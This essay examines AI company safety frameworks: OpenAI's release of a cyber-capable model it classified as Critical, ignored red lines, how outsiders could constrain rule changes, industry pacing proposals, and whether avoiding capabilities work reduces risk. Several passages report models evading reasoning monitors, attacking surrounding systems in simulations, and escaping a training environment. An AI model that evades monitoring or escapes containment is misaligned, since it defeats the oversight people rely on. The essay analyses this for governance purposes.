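OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally classified the model, Astra, as Critical. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared its safeguards good enough for release, and it released the model on September 3, 27 days after its first warning.

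### Did OpenAI do what its framework required?

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written the new standards. Instead, it stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and continued some training on a smaller scale.

OpenAI has a reasonable defense, because the duty to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level. In August, OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule this out. The framework requires additional safeguards for a model that OpenAI only expects to reach that level, and OpenAI added them. By the time it classified Astra as Critical, it had also described the safeguards it wanted. On this reading, the duty to halt never applied.

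On that reading, the trigger has a weakness. OpenAI chooses when to make the formal classification, so it can finish its safeguards before announcing both together. The company deserves some credit in this case, since acting on a suspicion was more cautious than continuing as normal until it was certain. But a less careful company could delay the classification and change nothing in the meantime.

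OpenAI also had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, although it had defined the Critical threshold. In April 2025, its framework listed security controls only for the High level, and the company expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it was still rewriting the document. It then had to decide what a Critical model required while it had one nearly ready to sell.

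The framework doesn't specify how strict the new standards must be or require outside approval. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by writing a standard it already met. The safeguards it chose do seem to have been substantial. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

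But one of those safeguards, reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, was getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still considered Astra better behaved overall. An outside reviewer might have agreed, but the framework didn't require the company to consult one.

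TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports another pause, after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20. The pause lasted until October 1. During it, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI was still developing a framework to make this a rule.

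By the time OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, it had divided its precautions into three stages: research, staff use, and public release. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and reviews a model before moving it to the next stage. These precautions apply even if a model hasn't crossed a threshold. That is sensible after two escapes, because the company may discover what a model can do only after the model has done it.

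### Red lines that nobody acted on

OpenAI at least responded when a model approached its threshold. David Manheim complains in *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* that developers have passed many other proposed limits, or "red lines," without much response. For example, people once suggested that AI systems should not act independently online, but companies now sell agents that do, and some let users turn off approval requests. Another proposed red line was an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running. When evidence of this appeared, people argued about whether it counted instead of deciding what to do.

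Manheim thinks this happens because abilities arrive gradually, so no single day stands out as the moment to act. By the time people agree on a definition, the product is already in use. He also argues that every ignored line makes the next one less useful. He fears that if an attacker someday used AI to kill dozens of people with a chemical weapon, the public would see one more crossed line instead of an emergency.

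Some of his examples are debatable. He believes current models could guide a novice through making chemical weapons, but a commenter replies that the real obstacles are equipment, materials and laboratory skill. His general complaint doesn't depend on that example.

Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines Manheim had criticized, replied that past failures are a reason to define limits better, just as murders don't make criminal law pointless. The comparison partly supports Manheim, since police and courts enforce criminal law. Manheim says he favors red lines backed by enforcement and objects to drawing more that nobody can enforce.

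The best answer to Manheim is that a trigger can change what people do if it comes with a definition, a response and someone responsible for carrying it out. Most of the lines on his list lacked at least one of these. OpenAI's cyber threshold had all three, although the response was incomplete. The company restricted its work within a day of deciding that Astra might have reached the threshold. But Astra also fits Manheim's pattern, because the company went from pausing some of its work on the model to releasing it with precautions in less than a month. The case is decent evidence that triggers can make a company strengthen its safeguards, but weak evidence that they can make it stop for long.

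Von Wendt also suggested setting rules for what developers do, such as how much computing power they may use or which tests they must run, instead of rules about what a model must never be able to do. Rules for developers are much easier to check. An inspector could establish whether a training run had internet access, but would need weeks of expert testing to find out whether the model could devise a new kind of cyberattack. But rules for developers can go out of date faster. If developers learn to build the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a limit on computing power will no longer stop them.

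## The case for giving others a say in revision

People who want others to have a say in revision argue that a rule's wording matters less than who can change it. OpenAI decided for itself whether Astra had reached a dangerous level, what safeguards such a model needed and whether it had met them, and a more precise threshold would not have changed that. Similarly, a researcher whose rule is "I will never do capabilities work" can drop it whenever she likes. She would find it harder to back out of "I will avoid most capabilities work unless two friends agree," even though it commits her to less.

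Suppose the company that promised to test every new model for 100 days now wants to test for only 50. The table lists conditions it could have accepted in advance, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the company must do first | How it could still make a bad cut |
|---|---|
| Announce the change | Put up with some bad publicity |
| Justify the change in public | Write a clever argument |
| Wait six months before the change takes effect | Plan ahead |
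| Consult someone with no stake in the result | Ignore the advice |
| Obtain that person's consent | Choose someone who agrees easily |
| Persuade lawmakers, because the rule is now a law | Lobby them |

The order is only rough. A six-month wait may stop a company that would happily ignore an adviser.

### Why a delay helps

In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule studied rules that make selfish people decide more fairly by keeping them unsure who will benefit. He gives the example of an official who regulates the stock market and has to put her investments in a blind trust. She may still want to get rich, but she can't tell which decisions would raise the value of her own shares.

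A delay can have a similar effect. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election of representatives. Pay rises are public, so voters can already punish members who vote for them, but Vermeule argues that the delay adds a further restraint by changing what members stand to gain. A member who votes for an immediate raise will certainly collect it, whereas a member who votes for a delayed one might lose the election and could be raising the pay of the rival who beats him. The delay does much less to restrain a member with a safe seat.

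The researcher with a well-paid offer could use the same device by writing, "Any loosening of this rule takes effect six months after I announce it." The offer will probably have expired by then, so she gains nothing from loosening the rule unless she expects similar offers. If she still wants the change, her reason is more likely to be about AI than about this salary. She can also keep thinking about the question in the meantime, which the firm view would advise against.

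She could avoid the delay by granting herself an exception. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning "to the present circumstances." Vermeule observes that the justices therefore didn't have to worry about how the same reasoning might work against them later. An exception for a single job has the same advantage for the researcher, so the delay should cover exceptions too.

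A researcher revising her own rule should also word the revision in general terms. Vermeule imagines a law imposing the death penalty on future thieves named Vermeule. Although the law would apply only to future crimes, legislators would know exactly whom it threatened. A researcher who rewrites her rule to permit "work at mid-sized companies in Oakland" has similarly written it for one employer.

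A delay does less to correct a company's bias, because a company that is racing today expects to be racing in six months, when looser rules will still suit it. But the delay would at least give the people who relied on the old rule time to object.

Delay also has drawbacks. Vermeule argues that rules of this kind can deprive decision-makers of useful information, and that people do less when they have nothing to gain. He thinks this helps explain why the Constitution places more such limits on Congress than on the president, since its framers feared too many laws and too little executive action. For safety rules, the same reasoning favors delaying only changes that loosen them, because a new safeguard that had to wait six months might come too late to prevent harm.

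### What binds AI companies now

Anthropic's original procedure required its board to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to the 2023 post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board.

OpenAI explains how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026. The document also covers the European Union's Code of Practice, which fills in the details of the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models.

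| Mechanism | Operative words | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board and the Trust, 2023 | The board approves changes "following consultations with" the Trust | A change that the Trust opposes |
| The Trust's powers since April 2026 | "the power to approve our selection of external reviewers" | A change to the policy itself |
| OpenAI's board committee | Staff present material updates to it "for oversight" | A change that the committee dislikes but does not stop |
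| SB 53, as OpenAI applies it | OpenAI publishes changes and reasons "within 30 days of the update" | A change that takes effect before outsiders hear of it |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | OpenAI updates its report on a model if something has "materially undermined" the case for accepting its risks | A company deciding that nothing has |

The Trust gained its newer powers in version 3.2 of the scaling policy. According to Anthropic, the Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company must brief it regularly. The Trust can also reject a reviewer, which will make it harder for Anthropic to pick a friendly one. But Anthropic granted these powers in the policy, so under the 2023 procedure the board could remove them after hearing the Trust's objections.

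The people with formal powers may also be reluctant to use them. A commenter under the 2023 post argued that Anthropic's board could legally fire the chief executive even if it expected shareholders to lose a lot, provided it had properly considered their interests, but doubted the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

Anthropic's other checks mostly concern violations. GovAI lists an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and a yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its main procedures. These help if Anthropic ignores its policy, but not if it rewrites the policy first, because following the new text isn't a violation. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could promise to get the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level, and thinks this would require little of the company.

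OpenAI lists only insiders as people who may propose an update to the legal framework, including the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of several departments and the company's executives. The legal department oversees the process. OpenAI also decides which updates are "material" and therefore need a published justification.

Thirty days is a long time in 2026 for a company to have to publish its reasons for changing a rule. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so it could loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish its reasons afterward, all within the deadline.

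The deadline may not cover OpenAI's most important promises. The company names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that applies under California's law, but its promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older document the foundation of its approach, including where it goes beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps its legal framework separate from its scaling policy. A company could therefore comply with the law's rules on updates while weakening a voluntary promise.

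Under its European duties, OpenAI records why it considers each model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Every six months, it has to consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and a serious incident can require an update sooner. Recording these conditions in advance is good practice, but OpenAI judges whether they have occurred, and it does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

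### What happened to the people OpenAI consulted

Consultation can improve a rule even when nobody has to follow the advice. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, writes that an early draft of the company's first Preparedness Framework did not settle whether OpenAI would release a model that it knew posed a Critical risk. A senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical models unless the company could lower their risk, and OpenAI adopted it.

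He was still uneasy because the chief executive could overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and he eventually resigned. Many or all of the others who had spoken up in that discussion later left too. He discovered that departing employees faced agreements under which they could lose millions of dollars in shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI could therefore have fired a dissenting member of the advisory group and then pressed that person to stay silent. OpenAI took steps to undo the arrangement after it became public.

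Saunders's account gives only his side, but it suggests that advisers can change a rule while a company is writing it and its leaders are willing to listen, and that they are much less likely to protect the rule later if the company can replace them.

### Rules that no company could change alone

Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will take the lead. An independent reviewer inside one company would still have to answer that argument. If every company had to follow the same rule, none could use the argument to drop it.

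In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework together and let third parties verify it.

Dario Amodei joined them that month, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. He also wants some control over the pace of the most advanced models and a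 speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait while there is no such law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, considers this hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes what he calls an optimistic assumption that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days. Under the proposed law, the six waits would total 360 to 540 days.

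Anthropic can also end its 14-day wait whenever it likes, and it calls the wait an experiment. Only Congress could repeal a waiting period that it had written into law.

A longer wait helps only if people use the time well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, a shared rule could bind every company to a pace that is still too fast.

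OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on November 30 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. This builds revision into the rule, since everyone expects the limits to move. Much would depend on who judges the safeguards. If each company judged its own, the limits would be no harder to pass than OpenAI's existing thresholds.

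A shared limit also needs a measurement that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. This is a serious problem for a shared rule, because a company can replace its own misleading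 measurement within weeks, while a group of rivals would have to agree on a new one, and some would be benefiting from the old one.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a related concern in June about an earlier OpenAI proposal for federal rules. OpenAI had described in detail how federal law would override state law, but had been much vaguer about the measurements, thresholds and assessors, and most of what the system needed to work did not yet exist.

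### Antitrust and regulatory capture

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The legal risk is a reason to prefer legislation to a private agreement, because companies can obey a law without agreeing with one another to hold back.

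But companies may shape such a law to suit themselves. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

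The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and reports burden small companies more than large ones, so they could protect the leaders from new rivals. A waiting period before the strongest models can help build their successors would mainly restrain the leaders, including Anthropic. Provisions that override state law deserve the most suspicion. Mowshowitz thought an earlier draft bill that leaked from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

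A federal AI law that companies could capture may not pass soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the new Democratic majority to be more willing to act from January, though the White House may resist.

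### Two people who must hear the case

A researcher can name two people who must hear her case before she changes a personal rule. Saunders recommends involving, at a minimum, people without a conflict of interest. If she wants to change the rule to take a higher-paying job, that excludes the recruiter, a future colleague and a husband who would share the salary. Saunders also distrusts people who have spent years building something and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about its dangers.

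At least one of the two people the researcher chooses should disagree with the change. She doesn't know yet which way she will want to change the rule against capabilities work, so she could choose people who disagree with each other. Maria thinks the rule should be stricter, and Tom, an engineer, thinks it was always too strict. Whichever way the researcher wants to change it, one of them will probably object.

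She should name them before any offer arrives, so that she can't pick whoever is likely to approve. When she wants a change, she sends both the old and new wording, what has happened since she wrote the rule, and how much money she stands to gain to each of them. They have two weeks to reply, and she answers their objections in writing. She does the same before making an exception or deciding that a job falls outside the rule.

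Neither friend needs a veto. She could promise that any loosening of her rules will take effect after one month if both agree, or six if either objects. She could still overrule Maria, but the offer that tempted her would probably be gone by then.

The man in the earlier example felt convinced 24 times that he should break his rule, and was right only five times. His case shows how much good reviewers might help. In a hypothetical version, he acts only if his reviewers approve, and a careful reviewer approves 80 percent of the good choices and 20 percent of the bad ones.

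| Who must approve | Good choices that go ahead | Bad choices that go ahead | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| One careful reviewer | 4 | 3.8 | 51% |
| Two careful reviewers who judge independently | 3.2 | 0.8 | 81% |
| One reviewer who tosses a coin | 2.5 | 9.5 | 21% |
| One reviewer who always approves | 5 | 19 | 21% |

The percentages are guesses. Two friends who read the same blogs will tend to miss the same mistakes, so asking the second may add little.

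### When reviewers are slow, captured or uninformed

Critics of outside review fear a reviewer like the coin-tosser in the table, who blocks half of all choices without improving the quality of those that go ahead. A reviewer who knows little about AI could be nearly as useless. Vermeule describes the same difficulty in law, where officials who revise an old decision often know more than the people watching them, so observers struggle to tell a justified revision from an opportunistic one. Reviewers therefore need access to private evidence, which is the best argument for Amodei's evaluators inside companies.

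A company that hires its own reviewer has a reason to look for one who always approves, which is no better than having no reviewer. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposed remedy for this "evaluator shopping." Evaluators would have no financial ties to the company, and a rating and assignment system would limit its freedom to choose the most lenient evaluators. GovAI reports that Anthropic considers broader outside review impractical for now because no well-established organizations exist to do it. GovAI argues in response that promising to work with such organizations would help create them.

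Delay does less harm if only loosening a rule has to wait, but the researcher may still lose a good job while Maria and Tom think. She can reduce that risk by asking them about likely offers before she receives any.

Sometimes the reason for a change is secret. A company may have found a weakness that it can't describe in public, or a researcher may be deciding whether to publish a hazardous idea. Saunders accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary but does not think a vague fear of leaks is enough to justify it. He would ask for a specific threat, backed by current intelligence. He also suggests consulting people in advance about hypothetical situations, which reveals no secrets.

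Each reviewer adds some risk of a leak. If each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret, as in Conjecture's example, the chance that both Maria and Tom keep it is about 90 percent. But they may be able to question the researcher's reasons without learning the idea. She could tell them that it might make training a model 20 percent cheaper, that she believes two other groups are close to finding it, and that publishing it would help her get a job.

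## Does avoiding capabilities work still reduce risk?

The researcher who wrote "I will not do capabilities work" in 2022 chose one of several rules that people in AI safety often treat as the same. These rules forbid different things, so she could keep one while breaking another.

| Rule | Something it forbids | Something it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Do no capabilities research | Speeding up training, even in secret | Selling a frontier company's products |
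| Publish no capabilities research | A paper on a cheaper way to train models | Using the same method privately |
| Do not work at a frontier company | Safety research at OpenAI | Capabilities research at a small company |
| Do not push the frontier | Releasing a model stronger than any rival's | Matching a model that a rival has released |

In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, 11 experts discuss whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance its capabilities. One recommended doing no capabilities research, or doing it privately if alignment research required it. Another cared most about publication and wrote, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." That expert would accept a job at an AI company that stayed behind the frontier and kept its research private. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, likewise explains that the company generally did not publish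 capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress.

*Do you work at an AI lab?* defends the rule against working at frontier companies, urging staff at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others to resign immediately and supplying a resignation letter. In 2023, Soares proposed the rule against pushing the frontier, which many people believed Anthropic followed.

The main reason for all four is that faster progress leaves less time for safety work. One of the 11 experts imagined a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without AGI to study, or 10 years with it. In this example, the world survives for only five years after AGI arrives. That is enough time for half the work, so researchers need 10 years beforehand to do the other half. If AGI arrives after nine years instead, they run out of time with 5 percent of the work undone.

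This reason supports a personal rule against capabilities work only if three other things are true. One person's work must noticeably affect how soon dangerous AI arrives, people must be able to tell capabilities work from safety work, and abstaining must not leave AI companies staffed by people who care less about the danger.

### How much time one person can buy

Suppose a researcher does one thousandth of the work that brings dangerous AI closer. If she stops for a year and nobody replaces her, dangerous AI arrives about nine hours later, which is a thousandth of a year. If the field has grown so much that she does only one hundred-thousandth of the work, the delay is about five minutes.

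| Her share of the work | Delay if nobody replaces her | Delay if someone 90 percent as productive does |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 8.8 hours | 53 minutes |
| 1/100,000 | 5.3 minutes | 32 seconds |

An important researcher could realistically have had the larger share several years ago. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top 10. He estimated his effect at a few tenths of a percent, or perhaps a few days in total.

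An ordinary engineer's share in 2026 is harder to estimate because there is no good count of the people whose work matters. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) quotes an expert who based an estimate on the roughly 6,000 authors attending NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, a number that one more person would have increased by 1 in 6,000. But much academic research does little to improve the largest models, so this figure probably understated the share of someone at a leading company.

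The field has grown since then. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed July's open letter on pacing, and AI systems now do a lot of the research, as Anthropic confirmed in its November declaration about automated research. If AI systems double the total work, each person's share halves. One hundred-thousandth is still only a guess at an engineer's share, but one thousandth is almost certainly too high for most engineers.

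Even a five-minute delay can matter, because everyone who works on safety gets to use it. Suppose the field once had 1,000 equal contributors and 50 safety researchers. When one contributor stopped for a year, each safety researcher gained a thousandth of a year, and together they gained about two and a half weeks of work. With 100,000 contributors and 5,000 safety researchers, the delay is a hundred times shorter, about five minutes, but a hundred times as many people use it, so the total gain is the same. Avoiding capabilities work therefore becomes less valuable only if safety research has grown more slowly than capabilities research. In both cases, though, the contributor would add 20 times as much by spending the year on safety research herself, so what she does instead matters far more than the delay.

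Her absence would matter more if others joined her. If 1,000 people who each did one hundred-thousandth of the work stopped together, they would delay AI by nearly four days a year, and companies would struggle to replace them all at once. Her absence would also matter more if she were unusually likely to make a breakthrough. If she had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an idea that saves the field a month, losing that chance would delay AI by 43 minutes on average, about eight times the five minutes in the table.

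Automation could eventually raise her share too. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the research and only 500 people did the rest, each person would do one five-thousandth of the work. If one of them stopped for a year, that could delay AI by an hour and three-quarters.

Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems much closer to being dangerous. If he is right, a day of delay is worth more in 2026 than it was in 2018, which partly makes up for the fact that avoiding capabilities work now causes less delay.

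Christiano and 80,000 Hours warn that slowing down now could lead to faster progress later. If chips become more plentiful while researchers hold back, someone could later use them all at once, giving people less time to adapt. This argument was stronger when developers used only a small part of the available chips. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, recorded for release in May 2026, Benjamin Todd said AI companies had almost used up existing chip-making capacity. There may now be much less unused hardware to cause a sudden jump in progress.

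### Is RLHF safety research?

People who worried about AI risk developed RLHF partly as a first step toward harder alignment problems, but it also made language models more useful to customers. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a chat assistant that anyone could easily use, and because models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training it on good sample conversations instead would have worked about as well.

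Christiano reexamined his work on RLHF but did not renounce it. He argued that researchers needed to try basic solutions before they could make progress on harder problems, and that several more ambitious methods use the same techniques. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3, which weakens the case for having developed RLHF so early.

He also thought others would have developed RLHF sooner or later. That reduces both his responsibility for any harm and his credit for any benefit. If someone else would have done the same work two years later, he gave both safety researchers and companies a two-year head start. Habryka recalled that people working on RLHF had once argued that nobody else was likely to do it. If they use that argument to claim credit for the benefits, they have to apply it to the harm as well.

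Anthropic separates its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science." Alignment capabilities covers methods such as RLHF that make models more helpful and honest, and alignment science tests whether such methods work. The researcher's 2022 rule doesn't settle whether she may work on alignment capabilities, and much of the disagreement about safety jobs concerns this kind of work.

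One expert who advised 80,000 Hours preferred to ask whether a project removes an obstacle to AGI, such as the expense of training large models. By that test, most student projects hardly matter, while a more efficient training method matters a great deal even if its inventor cares about safety. The test is more useful than the label "capabilities," but the obstacles change. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours expected work done after a model's initial training to speed up AI less than building larger models would. Two years later, OpenAI considered reinforcement learning, which comes after initial training, important enough to pause for safety reasons, so the earlier ranking may already be out of date.

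Automation makes the boundary between safety and capabilities work even less clear. A tool that stops AI agents from cheating on their tasks is useful for safety, but it also makes them better at AI research. People can still classify the extremes, such as a cheaper training method or a test for deception, and a rule that relies on the distinction works for those cases. For work in between, anyone following the rule has to estimate the work's effects.

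### Who takes the job instead

A commenter under *Do you work at an AI lab?* thought AI was more likely than not to kill everyone, but still advised worried employees to stay. The commenter argued that any replacements would be almost as good at capabilities research and care much less about the danger, and that employees who stayed could help demand a pause when the time came. Someone replied that the time had already come.

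80,000 Hours doubts that replacement makes much difference. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and high salaries suggest that it is short of talent. The organization adds that, by common-sense morality, people should avoid harmful work even if someone else would do it. In the earlier table, replacement removes 90 percent of the delay, so both sides are partly right. The commenter's argument therefore depends on whether a worried employee would use her influence.

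The evidence is mixed. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had quit over the years. He thinks most people who disagree with a company's mission stay only a couple of years. Even Saunders, who had helped strengthen OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, eventually resigned. But the employees who signed the July letter could speak as insiders only because they had taken the jobs. Amodei called for slower progress two months later, though it is unclear whether the letter influenced him.

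A job can also change the person who takes it. One expert in 80,000 Hours' collection would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there and came to think the risk was overblown, perhaps without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Todd suggests keeping close friends who will object, and giving them a written commitment about what would make you leave.

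Others under *Do you work at an AI lab?* proposed a strike or a union. The commenter who had advised staying expected strikers to be fired, but thought a strike might achieve something in a year or two. Another thought a strike by expensive researchers would attract too much attention for a company to fire them. One of them also pointed out that a union might care more about salaries than about catastrophic risk. Collective action avoids the main weakness of resigning alone, because a company can't easily replace a large group. It also gives the public a reason to ask what is wrong.

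80,000 Hours recommends some positions in safety research, security and governance at frontier companies, but it advises people to avoid most other jobs there, including engineering, marketing, fundraising and sales, unless they have great confidence in the company. On this view, a ban on working at frontier companies is too broad, but the researcher's ban on capabilities work is too narrow, since it would let her raise billions of dollars to train the next model.

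People can also object to taking safety jobs because a company may use its safety research to make continued scaling look acceptable, even if the research doesn't solve the most important problems. This objection has some force when an employee's findings can't delay a release. It applies less to someone who protects model weights from theft, since the models already exist.

### Who has become more or less cautious

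80,000 Hours has become more cautious about these jobs. In 2023, its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* named "many roles" with high potential to reduce risk and listed the possibility of shaping a lab's approach to governance as an advantage. By the August 2024 revision, "many roles" had become "some roles," and the organization advised against taking a job mainly to influence a company's culture or decisions.

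The facts had changed in between. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in late 2023, but he returned after employees threatened to leave, and board members lost their seats instead. In spring 2024, several senior safety employees left, citing a lack of support. 80,000 Hours cites both events, and they are good reasons to expect less from influence inside a company. But the organization's conduct has been less consistent than its advice. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a critic asked why the organization's job board still listed dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including some outside safety.

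The researcher davidad, known for his safety work at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, now thinks racing gives most people alive today the best chance of a good outcome. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes his view that voluntary slowdowns were "a nice idea in 2024," when they might have led to an international agreement. He no longer considered that plausible in 2026. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed his comments on voluntary commitments but did not explicitly endorse racing.

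Davidad's conclusion depends on how hopeless cooperation is, and that can change. Since the spring, Amodei has asked for a law to slow the most advanced development, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits. Neither proposal has produced an agreement, so davidad may still be right, but cooperation looks less hopeless than it did when he wrote. His argument is also about what companies should do. "We must race" is a weak reason for an engineer to take a particular job, because someone who does one hundred-thousandth of the work barely affects the race by joining it.

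Habryka reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The same post quotes him as saying that Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, though not because its old policy required one. Todd thinks such disagreements stem mostly from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who believes that alignment research can't work in time sees little benefit in a safety job, so any acceleration is enough reason to reject it, while a person who expects humanity to avoid catastrophe but wants to improve the odds may find the same job worthwhile.

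The researcher has good reason to rewrite her rule, but not to drop it. By avoiding capabilities work, she probably delays AI by only minutes a year. But a job that mainly helps a frontier company move faster would still do some harm, might change her views, and would take time she could spend on safety. She could write, "I will not take a job whose main effect is to speed up AI, whether in research, sales or anything else. I may work at a frontier company if the job is mainly about safety or security." This would close the loophole for fundraising and permit some jobs that her old rule left in doubt.

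### The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

In Anthropic's early years, many people in AI safety found the company reassuring because they believed, mostly from private conversations, that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a March 2022 interview by the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei said a company should give investors, employees and outsiders correct expectations and then meet them, "so no one is surprised by what you're doing."

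That year, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic employees told Ruben Bloom that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen later recalled having the impression, after a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, letting a rival go first. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a release.

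Anthropic's behavior at the time was consistent with this belief. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a March 2023 document, Anthropic explained that it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. It promised to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities but did not promise to stay behind the frontier. It argued that some safety research needed large models and that too much caution could leave careful researchers far behind.

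A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported that, according to an employee, Anthropic wanted to be near the front so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would intensify the race. The commenter already doubted this, because Claude seemed to have been better than any other public model when Anthropic released it.

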